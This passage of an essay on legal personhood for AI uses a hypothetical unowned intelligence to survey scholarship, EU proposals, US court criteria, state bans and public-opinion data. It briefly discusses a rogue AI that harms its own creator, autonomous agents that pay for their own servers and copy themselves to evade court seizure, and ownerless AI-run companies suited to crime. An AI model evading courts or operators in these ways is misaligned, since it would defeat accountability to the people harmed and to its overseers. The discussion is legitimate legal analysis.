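Commercial powers can also come in degrees. Kurki asks how far an AI's assets are separate from its owner's, and how far it can act without supervision. A bank's trading software has no money of its own, and every trade it makes binds the bank. A Roman slave could run a business with a separate fund, the *peculium*, but the master could take the fund back at any time. The SI has no owner, so its assets can't be mixed with an owner's and no owner can supervise it. A legislature that wanted a cautious trial would have to appoint a supervisor, perhaps with the power to cancel large contracts.

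The unpaid £5,000 is a harder test for Kurki's theory. He holds that an AI without ultimate value can have rights only as the administrator of a project that humans set up, such as a foundation for preserving an old manuscript, and no human set the SI's goals. But he also considers a case in which AI Inc. goes astray and begins to harm everyone, including its creator. He would still count the AI as holding rights under its contracts as long as the law recognised them, because a contractual duty must be owed to someone. The same reasoning suggests that the importer would owe the £5,000 to the SI, although Kurki was writing only about AI systems that humans build. He thinks a legal system that gave the rogue AI the protections of personhood would probably be making a moral mistake.

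Alexander and colleagues doubt that the law can mix these elements so freely. They distinguish fictional persons, such as companies, from non-fictional persons, such as human beings. The law creates a company and can dissolve it, or hold the people behind it liable. It recognises human beings as persons rather than making them so, and their rights to life and to freedom from slavery do not depend on what suits the state. An AI could be a non-fictional person even though people made it, because "natural" here is the opposite of "conventional", not of "manufactured". Alexander and colleagues would keep treating today's AI systems as objects, but they tentatively favour non-fictional personhood for some future systems with sufficiently human-like abilities.

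Alexander and colleagues hold that a fictional person always organises the rights and duties of existing people. When a river becomes a legal person, for example, the person is strictly an organisation of humans with responsibilities for the river. The SI has no such group, so it would have to be either an object or a being with fundamental rights. They expect a hybrid of the two to fail, and cite slavery, under which the law treated enslaved people as persons for some purposes and as objects for others.

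The comparison with slavery is powerful if the SI has a moral claim to full rights, because a partial status would deny it what it is owed. Otherwise, giving it only a bank account and the power to contract does it no injustice. As long as nobody knows whether it has this claim, a statute could make its commercial powers revocable and state that revoking them does not affect any protection it has for its own sake, so that its survival would not depend on whether it paid its debts.

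### The rule of law without personhood

Suppose that the importer, angry about its loss, persuades a government agency to order the deletion. Burgess and Chia Matallana describe the rule of law as a protection against the arbitrary use of state power. They use the digients in Ted Chiang's novella, digital creatures with some characteristics of people and some of property, to ask whether legal personality is necessary, or even sufficient, for that protection.

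Legal personhood does not seem strictly necessary in the invented case. A statute could forbid officials from ordering a deletion without published grounds, a hearing and an advocate for the SI. Those limits would bind officials even if the SI were legally a thing, much as animal welfare laws bind owners. But a thing cannot bring its own complaint, so if the agency skipped the hearing, the SI would depend on someone else with the right and the will to object.

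Personhood would not be sufficient either, because a government can treat a legal person arbitrarily if the courts are too weak to stop it. If the hosting companies delete the SI on their own initiative, they are not using state power, so the SI would need ordinary legal protection against private parties, like the protection people have against assault.

### Whether the case is too remote to guide law

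A legislator could fairly object that no SI exists, and that rules written for an imagined one would probably fit badly if a real one appeared. Chesterman says that granting AI personhood in advance would turn law into "prophecy", and possibly a self-fulfilling one. These objections are a good reason not to pass a statute on SI now.

The invented case can still help with real ones, because changing one fact at a time shows which answers depend on it. If the SI had a maker, the importer would have someone else to sue, but the SI's capacity to suffer would be the same. If its account were empty, suing it would be pointless, however intelligent it was. If it could not suffer, deleting it would be much easier to defend, but the importer's claim for £50,000 would be unaffected.

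The same facts matter for AI systems that are much more likely to exist. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* considers systems that outlive their creators and systems whose owners nobody can identify. If the translator turned out to have been written by a programmer who had since died, the importer's lawyers would start with the programmer's estate.

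## How courts, legislatures and the public have treated AI personhood

No court has had to rule on anything like SI. Liebman knows of only one government, Saudi Arabia, that has purported to recognise an AI, Sophia, as a person. American rulings on AI so far concern narrower questions. In 2025, for example, a federal appeals court decided that an AI system cannot be an author under the Copyright Act. Legislatures have gone further, mostly to rule personhood out.

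### Electronic persons in Europe

The best-known official proposal for AI personhood came from the European Parliament in early 2017. In a resolution on robotics, Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider making the most advanced autonomous robots "electronic persons". The resolution had no legal force. Novelli and colleagues explain that the proposed status was meant to help compensate victims. If a robot caused damage through its own decisions, and nobody could reasonably blame its maker or operator, the robot itself might have to pay.

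In an open letter, 156 AI experts from 14 countries opposed legal personhood for robots. Critics argued that manufacturers would use the robot to avoid liability, and that the supposed gaps in liability were exaggerated. The same can happen with companies, and courts sometimes disregard a company's separate personality to hold its owners liable. But Novelli and colleagues think the risk is easier to justify for companies, because separate personality encourages people to invest in a joint business, and an AI system seldom has a group of people investing together behind it.

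An expert group appointed by the Commission also rejected personhood. It proposed instead that operators of high-risk AI carry insurance and pay for harm even when they had not been careless. Manufacturers would pay for defects, including any caused by later changes they controlled. If the system's logs were missing, the law would hold the operator accountable. These rules address much of the argument for making designed AI systems electronic persons, but they would not help anyone harmed by SI.

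EU law has since treated AI as a product. The AI Act of 2024 regulates the firms that develop and use AI systems. A revised Product Liability Directive, adopted the same year, makes clear that software is a product, and member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. SI, which nobody designed, fits this framework badly because the AI Act defines an AI system as one designed to operate with some autonomy.

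Novelli and colleagues expected little European debate on personhood for years, partly because they saw no major technological shift coming. AI's progress since then has weakened that reason, though the EU's preference for holding firms responsible doesn't depend on that forecast.

### What American courts have looked for

A judge could also face the question without new legislation. To find out what American judges look for, the legal scholar Nadia Banteka searched case law from 1809 onwards for decisions on whether an artificial entity, such as a company, was a legal person. She found 53 cases, ten of them from the Supreme Court, and recorded which conditions the judges discussed in each.

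She found 32 different conditions. A basis in statute came up in 47 per cent of the cases and the right to sue and be sued in 40 per cent. In 15 per cent, judges considered whether a statute covered the entity implicitly. (Novelli and colleagues report 45 per cent for statute and 15 per cent for the right to sue, and seem to have mixed up the last two figures.)

Banteka points out that much of this reasoning is circular. A company can sue because it is a legal person, so its ability to sue can't explain why it became one. The same is true of its right to make contracts. She suggests that courts came to reason this way because companies were doing business before the law had a clear account of them, and judges legitimised the existing practice.

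An entity that no statute mentions would start at a disadvantage under these conditions. SI has no recognised right to sue, so a court reasoning in this way would conclude that it isn't a person. Its lawyers could argue that a general definition of "person" implicitly covers it, but the Pittsburgh elephants lost even under a definition that began with "includes". Some courts also asked whether the entity was made up of individual people, which SI is not. Of the qualities that make SI interesting, autonomy came up in only one decision (2 per cent of the cases), and intelligence and awareness came up in none.

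Banteka concludes that the case law does not support personhood for AI. But judges deciding the status of companies and public bodies had no reason to ask whether these were intelligent, so their silence on intelligence is little evidence of how they would respond to an intelligent entity. Her percentages also measure how often a condition came up, which may differ from how much it mattered.

Novelli and colleagues think courts might eventually recognise AI systems that had already exercised rights and filled social roles for a long time, much as companies had. On that view, SI would have a stronger claim after twenty years of honest trading than when it was first discovered. They also report former federal judge Katherine Forrest's suggestion that AI systems could rely on the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution. The clause protects "any person" within a state's jurisdiction, so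 SI would have to show that it was a person and that it was within a particular state's jurisdiction.

### Laws against personhood

In 2022 Idaho became the first American state to ban personhood for AI. The same sentence of the statute also bars it for "environmental elements", nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. The first draft said only "animals", which would have included human beings, and it had no exception for companies. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, replaced it within a week with a version that fixed both problems.

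Nichols told a committee that nobody was seeking such personhood in Idaho and that her bill was "proactive". One of her examples from elsewhere was an oak in Athens, Georgia, said to own itself under a nineteenth-century deed. Liebman replies that no judge has ruled on the tree's status and that the deed may never have existed.

Utah's 2024 law is more thorough. It bars courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature from granting or recognising legal personhood for eleven categories, including AI and the weather. It defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of either an individual or a person "other than an individual", so it rules out a status modelled on a company's as well as one modelled on a human's. The law binds Utah's judges unless a later legislature repeals it.

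The dispute between the single-right view and the bundle theory also affects how Utah's definition applies. At a hearing on the bill, Senator Michael Kennedy suggested that the state could give the Great Salt Lake a right to "be functional" without making it a person. The statute allows this only if it prohibits granting the whole bundle of rights, rather than each right that a person might have. The Nonhuman Rights Project challenged the law in January 2025, arguing partly that it violated the separation of powers. A trial court dismissed the case that May, finding the dispute unsuitable for a court to decide.

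Liebman, who runs an animal-justice programme at the University of San Francisco, sees both laws as a conservative reaction to the movements for animal rights and the rights of nature. The votes support his view, since Republicans across the two states voted 162 to 5 for the bills and Democrats voted 34 to 3 against. He also objects that the laws make little sense as theory, because Utah's sponsor said personhood meant being human "and that's it", even though companies are also persons there. That is a fair criticism of the sponsor's explanation, but the statute is easier to defend, because a legislature can have practical reasons to make companies persons that don't apply to lakes or software.

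More recent bills focus on AI. In April 2026 Tennessee enacted a law that excludes AI, computer algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine from the definition of "person", according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, but it stalled in the Senate, as reported in HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). The sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI.

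Bills were pending in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). That essay also lists North Dakota among the states with a ban, but Liebman explains that legislators there removed the prohibition from their 2023 bill and passed only a general definition of "person".

Whether these texts would cover SI depends on how they describe AI. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI by what a system can do, so a system's origin doesn't matter. Idaho's statute doesn't define AI, so a lawyer for SI could argue that "artificial" means made by people.

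| Law or bill | Wording closest to SI | Would it cover SI? |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | "Artificial intelligence"; "inanimate objects" | Arguable |
| Utah, 2024 | The same two terms; any nonhuman "member of a taxonomic domain" | Arguable, since taxonomic domains classify living things |
| Tennessee, 2026 | Algorithm, software program, hardware, any machine | Very probably |
| Ohio, pending in June 2026 | Any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognition | Yes |

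In the two arguable cases, a judge would probably still rule against SI, because the legislators clearly meant to reserve personhood for humans and their organisations. It would also be odd if an intelligence were exempt from the ban only because nobody had built it.

The Regulatory Review criticises the laws for having no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing new science. It suggests that a ban could lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or that a finding by a body such as the National Academies could trigger a review. Legislators can already repeal a ban at any time, but an expiry date would make them reconsider it even if no voter had asked them to. This would matter to SI, which could not vote or lobby for repeal.

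### Agents that outlast their owners

The closest practical counterpart to SI is an AI agent that keeps running after its owner has died or disappeared. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, describes a hypothetical agent that finds its own funding, pays for its own servers, and harms someone years after its owner's death. The researchers expect such cases to become common and see no technical obstacle to an agent that trades shares through accounts it controls.

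Such an agent could also serve a non-criminal purpose. People might get used to letting a particular AI settle a certain kind of dispute, and keep doing so after its owner died. The arrangement could work well for years, until the AI or its surroundings changed.

The researchers compare this agent to an arrested ship, whose owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. If nobody comes forward to defend the ship and pay, the court can have it sold. A court might similarly seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its core software.

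The comparison with ships is weakest on copying, because an agent could copy itself and carry on under a new name, which a ship under arrest can't do. The researchers liken this to a "phoenix company", which people set up to escape an old company's debts. They propose registering agents, so that a court could cancel an agent's registration and other businesses would then refuse to deal with it. The companies that supply the underlying language models would help by checking each agent's credentials before serving it.

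A simpler rule would require every AI to have a human or corporate sponsor. The researchers reply that sponsors can die or hide, leaving victims with no one to hold responsible. The registry proposed in *Law at the Speed of AI* excludes agents without a sponsor, but it could assign duties directly to those agents if the law ever recognised them as persons.

These agents differ from SI because people designed them, so a court can ask whether the designer was careless. An agent probably also relies on a language model from one of a few identifiable companies, which could cut it off. SI may not need any company's model, so registration would put much less pressure on it.

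### Companies run by software

The owner of an AI agent may be able to give it a legal identity under existing law. Under Shawn Bayern's scheme, a founder puts an AI in charge of a limited liability company and then withdraws. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki's summary that "anyone can confer legal personhood on an autonomous computer algorithm" by this method.

LoPucki thought this was dangerous and warned that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to arrest is most useful. Governments would struggle to stop them because they often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move its registration somewhere more lenient.

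SI could take the same route if it found one person willing to sign the papers and leave. The company would be the legal person, so SI could own property and sue in the company's name even in a state that refused to recognise SI itself. Idaho's ban on AI personhood expressly preserves the status of business entities. Liebman cites the scholar Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho should repeal the ban because it conflicts with the personhood of companies that AI runs.

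The sponsors of Tennessee's bill were worried about AI in company management, and in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) they mention robots that firms had appointed as chief executives. But excluding AI from the definition of "person" does not by itself stop a company from letting software make its decisions.

Ohio's bill is more direct and would prohibit an AI system from holding a leadership position in a business or owning property, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). That would obstruct Bayern's scheme in Ohio, but a founder could register the company in another state. The bill would also prevent an AI system from bearing liability, which would keep the makers of designed systems responsible but leave people harmed by SI with nobody to sue.

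### Public opinion

In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) surveyed 1,061 American adults, a sample meant to be nationally representative. They asked about nine groups, including AI that could feel pleasure and pain, "assuming its existence". Respondents were asked which groups include at least some "persons", insofar as the law should protect persons' rights, interests or well-being, and which groups should be able to bring a lawsuit in at least some cases. The table gives the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each proposition.

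| Group | Includes persons | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Humans in the jurisdiction | 91 | 91 |
| Humans outside the jurisdiction | 80 | 71 |
| Unions | 75 | 82 |
| Humans in the next 100 years | 64 | 44 |
| Humans in the more distant future | 62 | 41 |
| The environment | 54 | 61 |
| Corporations | 54 | 67 |
| Non-human animals | 48 | 48 |
| Sentient AI | 33 | 35 |

Sentient AI came last on both questions, so most respondents did not regard the capacity to suffer as enough. But corporations are legal persons in every American state and only 54 per cent agreed, which suggests that people weren't simply applying the legal meaning of "person". The figure for sentient AI is therefore weak evidence of whether people would let an AI hold money and pay damages.

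Respondents were more generous when the questions did not use the word "person". On a scale from 0 to 100, they thought sentient AI should have legal protection of about 50, roughly twice the level they believed it had. Their figure for corporations was slightly lower, at 48. Respondents were not told who had made the AI or whether anyone owned it. The survey also took place before chatbots came into general use, so opinion may have changed.

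Lawyers appear to be more sceptical about personhood. Martínez and Winter cite a separate survey of more than 500 American law professors, in which just over 6 per cent counted any artificially intelligent beings as persons under the law. Among the public, liberals were more likely than conservatives to endorse personhood for sentient AI, which matches the party split in Idaho and Utah. Political views made no significant difference to whether people thought sentient AI should be able to sue.
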